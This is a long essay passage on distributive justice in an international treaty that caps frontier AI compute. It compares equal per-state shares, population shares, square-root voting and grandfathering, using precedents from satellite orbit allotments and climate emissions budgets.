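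Those excluded have a better argument. Without a treaty, the Kenyan engineers are free to train whatever they can afford. The cap removes that freedom for everyone's safety, and a licence then gives it back to a few. The engineers can agree that frontier development is dangerous and still ask why the danger justifies stopping them but not a company in California. This does not prove that they have a right to build, because a ban without exceptions would fully answer their objection. Their argument also requires that the licensing body has authority over them or that Caney is right. Otherwise, on Nagel's view, they would have to take their complaint to their own government. If either condition holds, the body must identify a difference between the two projects that is relevant to who should build. The United States' veto when the treaty was written is not such a difference.

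## Equal shares for every state

The licensing body could answer the engineers by denying that any difference between countries matters and giving every state the same share. It would need no data beyond a list of members, and diplomats would find the rule familiar, since international law already treats states as equals. Supporters could put the argument like this:

1. States are legal equals.
2. A cap creates development rights that did not exist before, so no state has a prior title to one.
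3. When equals divide something to which none of them has a prior title, each should get the same amount, unless one of them can point to a relevant difference.

It follows that every state in the regime should get the same share.

### How far legal equality goes

Chapter I of the United Nations Charter bases the organisation on "the principle of the sovereign equality of all its Members". In law, this means that no state is subject to another and that all have the same basic rights. It does not mean they should hold equal amounts of anything. Citizens who are equal before the law can have very different incomes, and the same Charter gives five states permanent seats and a veto on the Security Council. Legal equality therefore gives each state the standing to claim a share but does not settle how large the share should be.

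One could dispute that the rights are new. American companies already train frontier models lawfully, and they could say that a cap takes away a freedom they are using. Every state has the same freedom, but it is worth a great deal to the United States and almost nothing to Tuvalu, a Pacific country of about ten thousand people. Shares meant to compensate states for losing it would therefore be very unequal.

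Supporters of equal shares have a better reply, based on the value that a cap would add to a licence. Today, a company that trains a frontier model has to compete with anyone who can afford to do the same. Under a cap, a licence would also protect its holder from competitors, because other states would have promised to restrain their own developers. That protection would last only as long as members kept the promise. Even the promise of a state with no developers is worth something, because that state could otherwise host someone else's data centre. On this argument, all members have an equal claim to the extra value that the cap creates, but not to the value that American engineers created before it. Because the claim is to value, money might satisfy it as well as a licence would.

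The argument also assumes that the parties dividing the total are states. Anyone who agrees with Caney that every human being has a claim will see an equal division among states as a very unequal division among people.

### Satellite orbits

Governments have already divided positions in geostationary orbit, a scarce resource, in roughly this way. A satellite in this orbit, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, keeps pace with the Earth's rotation and so stays above the same place, which suits television and telephone links. Satellites that use the same frequencies must keep apart to avoid interference. According to *Globalization, Stateless Capitalism, and the International Political Economy of Tonga's Satellite Venture* (van Fossen, 1999), the minimum gap was two degrees, which left room for 180 positions, or slots. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, coordinates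 them. Article 44 of its constitution requires members to use frequencies and orbits so that countries can have equitable access, taking into account the needs of developing countries and the geography of particular ones.

*BSS & FSS Plans*, by the ITU official Wang, describes two ways of sharing orbits. One serves states with an actual need in the order they apply, and the other reserves something for everyone in advance. Under the first-come rule, a government could claim an unused slot for free, without showing that it could pay for a satellite. By the late 1990s, American-owned satellites filled almost half the slots. Developing countries objected that the good positions would be gone before they could afford to use them. Van Fossen credits their fairly united pressure since the early 1980s with gradually changing the rules.

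According to Foggia and Mendas in *Effective space plans for satellite connectivity and broadcasting*, a 1977 conference reserved ten channels for each member state outside the Americas to broadcast television by satellite to its own territory, and a 1983 conference added the Americas. In 1988 governments adopted a further plan for other communications satellites. It aims, according to ITU's *Appendix 30B (Rev.WRC-15)*, to "guarantee in practice, for all countries, equitable access" to the orbit in certain frequency bands. Each state's share, called an allotment, consists of an orbital position, 800 megahertz of bandwidth and coverage of its own territory. States do not lose an allotment by leaving it unused. If a government starts a satellite project on its allotment but does not get it running within eight years, the project lapses and the allotment returns to the plan, still reserved for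 that country.

India, Nauru and Tuvalu have one allotment each, but the plan is not strictly equal. Russia has three allotments and Australia has five, four of which are for remote islands and Antarctica. The plan also guarantees only a minimum, since states can apply for additional satellites inside the reserved bands and the first-come rule still applies outside them. In the higher of the two reserved frequency ranges, the ITU (2023) counted 17 networks registered by Russia and 16 by France. Only ten states, seven of them European and none African, had converted any of their allotments into assignments for particular satellites.

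Other countries' satellites have also reduced the value of the guarantee. A state that wants an extra broadcasting satellite must ask the governments whose signals it might disturb, and for years it could count silence as consent. The ITU blames this practice for steadily weakening the protection of the reserved shares. Uganda's margin against interference on one link fell from at least 3.6 decibels in 2000 to about minus 22 in 2023, which means well over a hundred times as much interference as the plan's standard permits. Of the 55 states with badly damaged shares that could apply for replacements, 41 obtained them at a conference in 2023. The ITU reports that the conference also required a state's explicit agreement before others could degrade its share beyond a set tolerance. A licensing body that let active developers borrow unused compute quotas unless the owner objected would probably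 have the same problem.

### Tonga and its tenants

Tonga, a Polynesian kingdom of about 100,000 people, saw how much an equal right to file for orbital slots could be worth. In March 1990 its government claimed sixteen slots over Asia and the Pacific, almost 9% of the world's total, although it had no satellites. The idea came from Mats Nilson, an American who had been the chief strategic planner of INTELSAT, the intergovernmental satellite organisation, and who began lobbying Tonga's king in 1987. A private company, Tongasat, would rent out the slots for about $2 million a year each. Nilson and the king expected this to raise government revenue by about a quarter.

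Five INTELSAT members protested that Tonga was hoarding orbital slots to speculate on them. In 1991 Tonga kept six and gave up its other claims, but it soon added three more. With nine slots, it was the sixth-largest claimant in the world, after the United States, Britain, the former Soviet Union, China and Japan.

Tonga obtained these slots under the first-come rule. Its equal share under the 1988 plan is a single allotment. The case shows what happens when a state rents out a right it holds simply by being a state.

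There is a good argument that renting fulfils the purpose of an equal share. A satellite could cost more than $100 million, so if each state had to use its own slot or lose it, the benefit would have gone to countries that were already rich. Renting gave Tonga an income from a right it could not otherwise have used. Its tenants also charged less than their competitors. Van Fossen found that a transponder, or relay unit, on a satellite in a Tongan slot cost as little as $700,000 a year, well under half the usual price.

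Van Fossen, however, concludes that the venture benefited members of the ruling elite and did little for Tonga's development. The king's daughter came to own 60% of Tongasat, and in 1998 the company could not give a specific figure for how much the government had earned. This is a serious complaint, but it counts against paying any share to an unaccountable government, equal or not.

A worse problem for AI is that Tonga rented out its jurisdiction along with its slots. Van Fossen compares this to a flag of convenience, under which shipowners register in a country with low taxes and light rules. The practice has outlasted the original venture. In 2003 Tongasat bought an old satellite and moved it into a Tongan slot, and Via Satellite's *Tonga Maneuvers To Save Slot* (2003) noted that doubters could call it a placeholder to stop the ITU from taking the slot away. Twenty years later, according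 to de Selding's *SpaceX files 29,988-satellite W-band network*, SpaceX registered plans through Tonga for a huge constellation in lower orbits.

If frontier developers could shop for a regulator in the same way, equal shares would undermine the cap. The licensing body could prevent this by letting states rent out their quotas while doing the inspections itself. Whether renting would then defeat the principle of equal shares depends on what states are owed. If a state is owed a fair part of the cap's value, it gets that as rent. But rent doesn't help a state that wanted its own capability to avoid depending on foreign suppliers, and the projects would go to the companies that would have had them anyway.

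### Tuvalu and India

Equal shares per state are most obviously unfair between countries of very different sizes. If India and Tuvalu had the same quota, Tuvalu would have about 140,000 times as much per person. India and China, with more than a third of the world's people, would together receive about 1% of the total.

A model does not shrink as more people use it, so this comparison is less decisive for models than for some other goods. A model trained on India's quota could serve 1.4 billion people, just as one satellite beam can serve everyone beneath it. Running a model takes compute roughly in proportion to its use, so this defence of equal shares applies to training quotas but not to quotas for serving users. It also fails once a state rents out its quota, because the rent has to be divided among its people. Renting makes an equal share useful to the smallest states but much harder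 to justify to people in the largest. A rent of $1 million a year would be about $100 for each Tuvaluan and less than a tenth of a cent for each Indian.

### Shares too small to use

An equal quota may also be worth little. In the earlier example, each of the 193 equal quotas covered about a twentieth of a frontier run. The satellite plan had a similar weakness, because a right to a slot does not help a government that cannot pay for a satellite. The ITU also says the plan's technical assumptions are out of date. For instance, the plan is based on ground antennas 2.7 or 5.5 metres across, much larger than the dishes now in wide use.

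States can get round this by pooling. In June 2025, sixteen southern African countries asked the ITU to waive its fees on seven satellite filings that Angola would make for all of them (ITU, *Proposal for Exemption of Cost Recovery Fee for Seven Submissions*, 2025). Equal quotas would suit this sort of cooperation because any twenty states could together reach the minimum for a frontier run, and no particular state would be indispensable. Lesotho's quota would be as useful as Germany's. The 193 states could form nine such groups, and the thirteen left over would have to join one of them or train smaller models. But the groups would still need chips and engineers, and the countries that had those could set the terms.

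### States that split

Under a strict rule of equal shares, a country that split in two would double its share, and two countries that merged would halve their combined share. With divisible quotas, a split that turned 193 members into 194 would reduce each other country's quota by only about half a per cent. Licences are harder to adjust, since the licensing body would have to issue another one after a split or take one away after a merger.

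When governments fix the list of shares instead, as they did in the satellite plan, it can become outdated as countries split or merge. In 2023, Yugoslavia's allotment still covered the territory of six successor states. Seven countries that had joined the ITU after the plan's adoption, including Croatia, Serbia and South Sudan, asked for allotments, but the agency could not find any of them an orbital position that did not conflict with existing claims. They had to send 55 proposals to the governments that might be affected. In *Inclusion in the Fixed-Satellite Service Plan (Appendix 30B Plan) of New Allotments* (2023), the seven countries and Slovenia suggested that Slovenia take over the Yugoslav allotment. Germany and Yemen, which were each two countries in 1988, still have two allotments each. Germany's are centred on the old West and East Germany. A compute regime could avoid such mismatches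 by recalculating quotas whenever its membership changed.

Someone would still have to decide what counts as a state. Taiwan is important to chipmaking but is not a member of the United Nations, so a rule of equal shares for UN members would give it nothing. Shares per state would also make diplomatic recognition more valuable and more open to bargaining. Tonga switched its recognition from Taiwan to China in 1998, and van Fossen cites Beijing's promise to help it earn money from its satellite slots as a major reason.

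### An equal share of nothing

A universal ban on training frontier models also satisfies the principle of equal shares, because every state's share is zero. A ban avoids most of the difficulties above, since a state cannot rent out a share of zero and gains nothing by splitting in two. Negotiators therefore cannot use the principle to decide how high to set the cap, and a government that wanted no frontier development could endorse the principle without conceding anything.

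MIRI's draft is close to a ban, apart from its exceptions. It would stop both the Kenyan engineers and the company in California. This may not fully answer the engineers' complaint, because the company could keep the models it had already trained, while the engineers would have neither a frontier model nor permission to build one.

Whether this is unfair to them depends partly on what would have happened without a ban. The American share of new compute has been rising, so without a ban most countries would probably fall further behind. Kenya might do better under a ban that stopped the leaders where they were. A country only a year or two behind has more to lose, because the ban would turn a temporary lag into a lasting one.

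By Pogge's reasoning, however, the fair comparison is with other treaties that would have worked as well, rather than with no treaty. A ban that required the owners of existing models to offer everyone access on equal terms would be just as safe in most respects and much fairer. Miotti's ban on possessing systems above the threshold would remove the leaders' most visible advantage, but they would keep their chips, engineers and wealth, and hospitals and schools in every country would lose useful systems.

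Those advantages would matter most if the ban ended, because the countries with the most chips and the most experienced researchers could build first. A state without them would therefore have good reason to insist, before signing, on a rule for sharing development rights after the ban and an equal vote on when to lift it.

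## Shares in proportion to population

If every human being has a claim, a fair rule should give an Indian as much as a Tuvaluan. The usual way to do this is to treat people as the claimants and governments as their agents. *Just Emissions* (Caney 2012) distinguishes fundamental rights-holders, who have a right because of their own interests, from derivative rights-holders, who have one only as a means of protecting somebody else's interests. On this view, a Kenyan has a fundamental claim to part of what a cap allows, and the Kenyan state has a derivative claim to hold that part for her.

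The formula is short:

*a country's share = its population ÷ the world's population*

An equal split of the illustrative cap of 10^27 FLOP a year among the world's roughly 8.2 billion people would give each person about 1.2×10^17 FLOP, which one H100 performs in about two minutes. India and China would each get about 17%, or 1.7×10^26 FLOP. The United States, which has received 72% of AI compute since 2022, would get about 4%. Kenya would get about 7×10^24 FLOP, and sixteen H100s could use up Tuvalu's share in less than a day.

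Allocating shares by population removes some of the oddities of equal shares per state. A country would gain nothing by splitting in two, because the two halves together would have the same population. Taiwan's 23 million people would count whether or not other governments recognised Taiwan, although someone would still have to hold their share.

The formula needs a census and a decision about whom to count. In the United Arab Emirates, where nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, the share would be far smaller if negotiators counted only citizens. They would also have to decide whether to update the figures. Fixing them in one year would give nothing for children born later, while updating them would reward governments whose populations grow.

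### Dividing the atmosphere

Philosophers and governments have argued about this formula for more than thirty years in the debate over climate change. The atmosphere can absorb only so much greenhouse gas before warming becomes dangerous, so a limit on emissions raises the question of how to divide the permitted amount. *Must a Just Distribution of Emissions Shares Respect Territorial Claims* (Mathie, 2022) states the argument for dividing it in proportion to population: emitting uses up the atmosphere's capacity to absorb gases, and nobody has a stronger claim to that capacity than anyone else.

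Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain, of the Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi, made the idea politically influential in 1991 with the pamphlet *Global Warming in an Unequal World*. In it they criticized a ranking of countries by the World Resources Institute, an American research group. Oceans and forests absorb part of what people emit, and the institute had credited each country with a share of this absorption in proportion to its emissions, so the biggest emitters got the biggest credits. Agarwal and Narain divided the credits by population instead. Countries that emitted less than their credits would then have a surplus they could trade.

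According to India Environment Portal's *Debate renewed on blame for global warming*, the recalculation raised the American share of net emissions from 17% to 27.4% and cut China's from 6.4% to 0.57%. The developed countries' combined share rose from 52.6% to 67%, and to 78.5% with better data on deforestation. Most of this shift came from changing the rule for sharing the credits, while the countries' actual emissions stayed the same.

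A rule that cut rich countries to a per-capita share overnight had little chance of adoption. The British campaigner Aubrey Meyer therefore proposed "contraction and convergence". The world total would shrink every year, and national shares would move gradually from current emissions to equal amounts per head. A simple version for a transition of T years would be:

*share in year t = (1 − t/T) × current share + (t/T) × population share*

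Applied to compute over ten years, this approach would cut the United States' share from 72% to 38% in the fifth year and 4% in the tenth. The gradual change would give American companies time to adapt and other countries time to train engineers and build data centres.

Robiou du Pont, Dekker and colleagues (2025) show in *Effect of discontinuous fair-share emissions allocations immediately based on equity* that any path beginning at present emissions rewards countries for having done little, and that the reward grows whenever analysts update the path from a newer and higher starting point. The same would happen with compute. Suppose a ten-year convergence toward population-based shares begins in 2027 and brings the American share down to 38% by 2032. If negotiators delayed the start until 2032 and the American share had risen to 78% by then, the United States would hold 78% that year instead.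 Every government that could afford chips would therefore have a reason to buy them before signing an agreement.

Robiou du Pont and colleagues avoid this by applying their principles immediately. Under both of their methods, the allocations of the United States, Canada and Australia fall below zero before 2035. No country could cut its domestic emissions that fast, but they argue that it could pay for reductions elsewhere instead. A compute regime could similarly assign quotas by population from the first day and let American developers buy what they needed from other countries, so the disruption would be financial.

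That bill could be very large. For climate, *Navigating the black box of fair national emissions targets* (Dekker, Daioglou and colleagues, 2025) estimates the total flow of money between countries at $0.5 trillion to $7.4 trillion in 2030.

### What the choice of principle does to a national budget

The best recent evidence on how much the principle matters comes from *Tracking country-level mitigation progress using NGHGI-consistent carbon budgets* (Weber, Brunner and Knutti, 2026). A carbon budget is the net amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit before warming passes a given limit. Weber and colleagues set out to correct an error in how researchers divide this budget among countries. Climate models and national inventories use different methods to count the carbon that forests absorb, and inventories leave fuel for international flights and shipping out of national totals.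 Fixing both mismatches cut the world's remaining budget for an even chance of staying within 1.5°C by 47%, to 109 billion tonnes as of 2024.

They then divided the corrected budget among 197 parties to the UN climate convention using many methods. For individual countries, the choice of principle often mattered more than the correction, which had halved the budget.

If equal shares per head ignore past emissions, every country gets something as long as any of the world's carbon budget is left. With 109 billion tonnes remaining, each person alive today would get about 13 tonnes, and the United States about 4.5 billion, roughly what it emits in a year. But Weber and colleagues used five methods that count emissions since 1990, four of them versions of equal shares per head, and found that the American budget for 1.5°C had turned negative around 2000. Nigeria's budget stayed positive under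 every method. China's did too, except where the method gave heavy weight to economic capacity since 1990. Across the five methods, between 64 and 85 countries could have used up their fair share by 2025.

The choice of principle also matters for smaller budgets. For Austria's buildings, *Future Life-Cycle Greenhouse Gas Emission Scenarios for the Austrian Building Stock* puts the 2°C budget at no more than 273 million tonnes if Austria is held responsible for its emissions since the Paris Agreement of 2015, and at 698 million under grandfathering.

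"Equal per head" covers several rules, so two governments could both endorse it and still disagree about whether the United States has any of its emissions share left. Caney classifies these rules by how they treat past emissions. Some ignore them, some deduct them, and Meyer's version lets high emitters keep more than an equal share for a while.

No treaty binds governments to any of these rules. Under the Paris Agreement each country sets its own target, and Weber and colleagues think national carbon budgets are unlikely to drive negotiations directly, though the budgets do have some influence. When a group of older Swiss women brought a case against Switzerland, the country's failure to quantify a national budget was central to the European Court of Human Rights' reasoning.

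### Why one good should be equal

The lawyers Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein prefer population shares to shares based on existing emissions, but they think both serve justice badly. One of their three objections in *Justice and Climate Change* (Harvard Project on Climate Agreements, 2008) is that a rule based on population is a clumsy way to help the poor, because some populous countries are rich and some small ones are very poor. If a compute cap were divided by population, Germany would get about six times as much compute as Rwanda.

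Their second objection is that people in different countries gain different amounts from the treaty itself. Warming is likely to hurt India far more than Russia, so an Indian and a Russian with equal permits don't benefit equally overall. The objection applies less to a cap on frontier AI if the danger is human extinction, because everyone has the same stake in avoiding that. It applies more if the danger is that one country gets far ahead of the others, because a cap would then protect people outside the leading country much more than people inside it.

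The remaining objection is that wealth given to a poor country's government may never reach its citizens. Posner and Sunstein conclude that rich countries should help poor ones openly, by paying for emissions cuts and for protection against climate damage.

Posner and the law professor David Weisbach later argued in their book *Climate Change Justice* that the treaty should not include any redistribution. According to *David Weisbach*, a profile from the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, they think this may be the only way to get an effective agreement, and that poor countries would suffer most without one. *Climate Justice*, a review in the Michigan Law Review, accepts that aggressive ethical claims could prevent a deal but argues that Posner and Weisbach give justice too little weight, since rich countries bear a special responsibility for the problem.

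Caney also rejects equal shares of emissions, but he is an egalitarian and finds Posner and Weisbach's critique unpersuasive. He argues that egalitarians care about people's whole package of goods. Nobody thinks that justice requires everyone to have the same number of shoes. If one person has fewer emission permits and correspondingly more of something else, an egalitarian has no reason to object, provided that neither person falls below what they need to live decently.

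Caney considers the reply that the atmosphere is special because it belongs to everyone. He answers that other things do too, such as the minerals of the deep seabed, fish on the high seas, the radio spectrum and the geostationary orbits that Tonga rented out. Someone who believes in sharing the global commons equally should want everyone to have an equal share of its total value, which is compatible with very unequal emissions.

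Caney also considers goods that we do divide equally, whatever else people have, such as votes. We wouldn't let a citizen have half a vote in return for a larger pension, because equal votes express people's equal standing. He thinks emission permits are more like holidays or restaurant meals, which have no such meaning.

His other main argument is that permits matter only for what they help people do. If A may emit one tonne of carbon dioxide and B only three-quarters of a tonne, but the government improves B's energy efficiency so that both get the same amount of energy, B has lost nothing. Solar panels or hydroelectric dams could have the same effect. Caney therefore starts from what people can claim as a matter of justice, such as food and health care, and works out the emissions this requires. He treats a fair distribution of emissions as a by-product of justice in general.

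The argument about substitutes is stronger for compute than for carbon. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a country whose training methods were about eight months ahead could match another country's results with half the quota. People can also use a model trained on someone else's quota, as in the example of the hospital in Nairobi. If the claim is to the benefits of AI, equal quotas per head are at best an indirect way to satisfy it.

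A decent defence of the simple rule is that it need not achieve justice on its own, because governments can correct inequalities of wealth with money, which suits that purpose better than permits do. The rule then only has to divide the permits among people who disagree about other matters. Caney thinks this defence underrates how much bargains depend on linking issues. He points to the treaties that protect the ozone layer, where poor countries accepted limits on certain chemicals in a deal that included new technology, financial help and the threat of trade restrictions. Brazil, South Africa, India and China have likewise insisted that any division of emissions take account of their development needs. A licensing body that offered only quotas could expect the same resistance.

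Caney's comparison with holidays may not apply to frontier AI. If the right to build the most capable systems gave its holders power over other people, it would be more like a vote than a holiday. But a share of two minutes on an H100 gives nobody any power, and the argument from power supports joint control of projects better than separate quotas.

### Where compute differs from the atmosphere

The case for equal shares of the atmosphere starts from the fact that nobody made it. This is a little too simple, because forests account for a significant part of carbon absorption, and Mathie asks whether countries' territorial claims to their forests limit what other people may claim. The problem is much bigger with AI, since companies designed the chips, raised the money and hired the researchers. An engineer in California can plausibly say that she has a stronger claim to a frontier model than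 someone who had no part in making it.

Two considerations weaken her claim without removing it. First, Caney doubts that even legitimate ownership entitles owners to the entire value of the natural resources within a state's borders, and sees competing claims that call for a compromise. One could say the same of AI, which also relies on knowledge inherited from everyone. Second, negotiators would set the cap, and so the total to be divided, according to how much frontier development the world could safely tolerate. No company produced that tolerance, and if the drafters are right about the danger, everyone bears the risk that the licensed projects impose. Nobody has a better claim than anyone else to impose that risk, so the comparison with the atmosphere holds in this respect.

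But people who bear a risk have a claim to a say in whether others may impose it, to protection against it, and perhaps to payment, so this argument supports equal shares of those things rather than of compute. It would be strange to compensate people for bearing a risk by permitting them to impose some risk on others.

Harms from emissions and from AI training also add up differently. Kulionis, Froemelt and Pfister (2021), in *Multiscale Orientation Values for Biodiversity, Climate and Water*, explain that climate change is a truly global problem because only total emissions count, wherever they occur. Ten thousand training runs of 10^22 FLOP use as much compute as one run of 10^26, but in the treaty drafters' view only the large one might produce a system that nobody could control. A safe total of emissions can therefore be divided into per-capita shares, but a per-capita share of compute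 might be safe or dangerous, depending on how its holder combined it with others.

Almost any amount of permitted emissions is useful, since it lets someone cook a meal or run a bus, but a country needs a large quota to conduct a frontier run. In the running example, a run takes a tenth of the world's annual total, so a country would need a tenth of the world's people, about 820 million, to conduct one on its own quota. Only India and China have that many. The United States and the European Union combined would fall just short. The African states would have enough for one run if they all pooled their quotas. So a rule that treats every person alike would leave two countries with frontier projects and 191 without, unless countries traded quotas or formed groups.

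Trade would at least treat people evenly. If developers paid $50 billion a year for the entire cap, each person in the world would get about $6, and Kenya would get about $340 million. But Caney reports that the philosophers John Broome and Andrew Williams each argued to him that if every permit is tradable, handing out permits amounts to handing out money, which doesn't need a special rule. Once quotas are for sale, the licensing body would be dividing $50 billion and would have to explain why a Swiss person should get as much of it as a Kenyan.

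Finally, past use counts differently for compute than for carbon emissions. Carbon dioxide from 1990 is still in the air and leaves less room for everyone else, which is why Weber and colleagues can calculate a negative American budget. Training GPT-4 did not use up any compute that Kenya could have today. Past training runs did give the leaders an advantage in skill and income, so a history-sensitive rule for AI would have to base what they owe on those gains rather than on the compute they used.

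### A share held by an unelected government

Ghana and Saudi Arabia have about 35 million people each, so the formula would give each a quota of about 4×10^24 FLOP. Ghanaians can vote out a government that misuses their quota, but Saudis cannot, because the king appoints the government and the country has no elected national parliament. If a state holds its quota only on behalf of its people, the licensing body has to ask whether the Saudi state can do so.

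The body allocating quotas could refuse to hand over the quota, but then 35 million people would lose their share because of a government they did not choose and cannot remove, which contradicts the idea that the claim was theirs. Or it could hand the quota over and accept the consequences. The government might sell the quota and keep the money, as Posner and Sunstein fear, or use it to train a model that helps the police watch the people for whom the government supposedly holds it.

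Caney discusses a general version of this problem, which he calls the argument from the unreliable trustee. Someone who doubts that parents will spend money on their children can give the parents vouchers that can be spent only on the children. He regards this as sensible policy but not as an account of what justice requires, and this seems right for compute as well. People still have their claims when the trustee is bad, but the licensing body should satisfy those claims in a different form.

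The licensing body might sell the Saudi quota and spend the proceeds on medical or educational services that reach people directly, though the government could still block them because it controls the networks. The body could instead send people cash, but at $6 a head the cost of delivery would use up much of it. It could also hold the money in trust until the country had an accountable government, which might take a long time. All of these options are better than giving the government a right to build, but they require the licensing body to judge which governments are fit to hold a share. A body in which the United States and China had the decisive votes would not be trusted to do that impartially.

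Allocating rights by population gives the most to the governments of large countries, even when those governments do not answer to their people. The Chinese government would hold 17% of the world's development rights because it governs 1.4 billion people, though they cannot vote it out. This weakens the case for population shares, which rests on the claims of individual people. Equal shares per state would also go to unelected governments, but the case for them does not rest on those claims. Population shares are easier to defend for benefits, which can sometimes reach people directly, than for licences and quotas, which must pass through the state.

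### The square-root rule

Votes also have to pass through governments, and a well-known rule for this falls between one vote per state and votes by population. In 1946, during discussions about how to organise the new United Nations, the British psychiatrist and mathematician Lionel Penrose proposed giving each country a vote proportional to the square root of its population.

Penrose considered a system in which people in each country vote on an issue and their delegate casts the country's whole vote with the majority. A person affects the outcome only if her vote decides the national result. If everyone votes independently and is equally likely to vote either way, the chance of this in a country of *n* voters is about √(2/(π*n*)). The chance falls as *n* grows, because larger countries usually have larger margins, but only in inverse proportion to √*n*.

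Take India, with 1.4 billion people, and Ghana, with 35 million, and treat everyone as a voter. India has forty times as many people. An Indian's chance of deciding the national result is about one in 47,000, and a Ghanaian's about one in 7,400, which is 6.3 times as high. To make up for this, India's vote should count 6.3 times as much as Ghana's, and 6.3 is the square root of forty. If the two countries divided 100 votes between them, the three rules would give:

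| Rule | India | Ghana | Votes per Ghanaian, compared with an Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per state | 50 | 50 | 40 times as many |
| Square root | 86 | 14 | 6.3 times as many |
| Population | 98 | 2 | the same |

If these were the only two members, India would win every vote under either of the last two rules. Penrose's result holds only in a larger body where no single member dominates and the majority threshold is suitable. Poland campaigned for square-root voting in the European Union in 2007, but the other governments did not adopt it.

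Penrose's argument for the square root is entirely about persons, since it aims to give each of them the same influence, although the rule looks like a compromise between states and persons and diplomats might accept it as one. The argument also applies only to votes. A Ghanaian has no evident claim to 6.3 times as much compute or income as an Indian, so a licensing body that used the square root to divide quotas would be compromising between two principles without an independent reason. It would also bring back some of the reward for splitting up. A country that divided into two equal halves would raise its combined weight by about 41%, compared with 100% under equal shares per state.

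The square-root rule is better suited to votes in the licensing body. China's vote would weigh about twice as much as America's, compared with four times if votes were proportional to population, and small countries would have enough weight for others to seek their support. But the rule assumes that people vote independently of their neighbours. Where a whole country tends to think alike, say because it has no chips and wants cheap access, large countries deserve more weight than the square root gives them. The rule also assumes that delegates follow the majority in their countries. Saudi citizens have no chance of deciding how their delegate votes, so giving the delegate more weight would increase only the king's influence.

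## Shares in proportion to existing capability

Equal shares per head would force American companies to buy most of the quota they needed from other countries. Grandfathering would let them carry on much as before. In its simplest form the rule is:

*a country's share = its existing capability ÷ the world's existing capability*

If negotiators measured capability by the AI compute each country has received since 2022, the illustrative cap of 10^27 FLOP a year would give the United States enough for seven frontier runs and China enough for one. All other countries together would get 1.8×10^26 FLOP, enough for only one frontier run in most years, even if they pooled it.

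The American share mostly measures what a few companies have bought. The United States would hold the quota, but it would have to base its claim on what those companies did or on what the country did to make that possible.

Governments often ration things this way, but philosophers rarely defend it. In 2009 Caney wrote that he knew of no moral or political philosopher who defended grandfathered emission rights. Bovens quotes this remark in *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights* (2011) and then argues for a limited version of grandfathering. Four claims are easy to confuse, though each needs its own argument: that the leaders developed the capability first, that they earned their position, that they planned on keeping it, and that they will not sign any other agreement.

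### Getting there first

The English philosopher John Locke argued in 1690 that someone who works unowned land comes to own it without anybody's permission, provided that he leaves "enough and as good" for others and takes no more than he can use. Nozick turned the first condition into what he called the Lockean proviso, under which taking something is legitimate only if it leaves nobody worse off.

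Bovens applies this to the atmosphere. Before the industrial revolution it could absorb far more greenhouse gas than people emitted, so the first factories harmed nobody. On this argument, once further emissions would do harm, newcomers could not add to them, but existing users had a claim to what they were already using. He compares the atmosphere to a lake where families have kept boats since 1800. By 1960 it is crowded, so the authorities license the existing boats and make newcomers buy a permit from an owner. Few people would call this unjust. Bovens also points out that the European Union considers how much each country's economy depends on fishing when it sets quotas, rather than dividing them equally per head.

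A cap on frontier AI would restrict a previously open activity, much as a catch limit restricts fishing on a lake. In 2020, OpenAI's training of a model did not stop anyone else from training one. The leading developers built data centres and research teams as fishers build fleets, and they could argue that the treaty should exclude newcomers before it makes existing developers cut back.

Strictly applied, though, the argument protects much less than the leaders now have. Bovens thinks a claim can come only from use that predates the first breach of the proviso, even if nobody noticed the breach at the time. Expansion after that date calls for redress. A cap presupposes that frontier development endangers other people, so negotiators would have to say when the danger began. If they dated it to the first training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the threshold in both treaty drafts, it began around the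 end of 2021. Companies have installed most of the world's AI compute since then. A Lockean would then base the shares on capability in 2021 and might ask the leaders to compensate others for some of their later expansion. The leaders could reply that today's models are harmless and the danger lies ahead, which may be right but would also support a much higher cap.

The more serious objection is that the proviso still applies after someone has acquired a thing. Nozick imagines a desert in which every well but one runs dry. The owner of the last well may not charge whatever he likes for water, unless his well survived because he took better care of it than the others did of theirs. Bovens reads this as a general limit on property, under which owners may keep things that others would benefit from having back, unless the loss to others is huge and the owner's good management doesn't explain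 his advantage.

Under a cap on frontier AI, the treaty would fill in the other wells deliberately. However skilled the remaining developers were, they would owe their exclusive position to everyone else's promise to stop. So a consistent Lockean would let them keep their licences only if they sold access on reasonable terms. The proviso probably wouldn't require much more than that, because it only forbids leaving people worse off than they would otherwise have been, and the freedom to train a model they could not afford was worth little to the Kenyan engineers.

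Bovens expects shares to start out unequal and steadily converge. He says it would border on "moral madness" to fix American and Indian emissions per head permanently at, say, the old ratio of 100 to 1. He would balance respect for early investments against redress for later pollution, the needs of poor countries and the avoidance of waste. He also says that good stewardship counts for less with each generation that inherits the resource. In AI, the people who built the lead still run the companies, so their claim has not weakened in this way. But their chips will wear out much sooner than a steelworks, so a transition that respected their investments could be short.

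First possession also has to be fair. A homesteader who blocks the only road to the commons cannot claim to have left plenty of land for others. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. To limit the spread of advanced AI to China, it has also targeted the only machines that can print the most advanced chips, which the Dutch company ASML makes (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager 2024, *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*). China's 10% share of world compute is therefore partly a result of American policy, and a rule based on current holdings would reward the United States for keeping chips from its main competitor.

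American negotiators could answer that Locke requires people to leave land for others, not to sell them ploughs. This answer is reasonable for chips that American firms design, but weaker for the Dutch chipmaking machines that Washington pressed the Netherlands not to sell. The objection also helps China much more than Kenya, which lacks compute mainly because it lacks money. Negotiators could address most of the objection by using capability figures from before October 2022, when the broad US chip export controls began.

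### What the builders deserve

The argument from desert is that a country should get a large share because it contributed a great deal to making frontier AI possible. Unlike a claim of first possession, this argument depends on the value of what the country did.

Contributions to AI do not match holdings of compute. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost every leading AI chip, and it needs machines from the Dutch company ASML to do so. Many of the researchers in American laboratories took their first degrees in China or India. If shares followed contributions, Taiwan and the Netherlands would have a strong claim to large shares, although neither is home to a frontier developer. All of these contributors also drew on the stock of knowledge that Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe as humanity's joint inheritance.

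The best reply is that everyone inherited the same knowledge and only some people did anything with it. If two people use the same library and one of them writes a good book, she deserves credit for it, however much she learned there. This seems right, but that credit entitles her to royalties and doesn't let her decide who may write the next book. Patent law gives inventors more control, but a patent usually ends after twenty years and the inventor has to publish the invention. Desert is a much better argument for letting AI companies keep part of their profits than for letting them, or their governments, hold most of the world's development rights.

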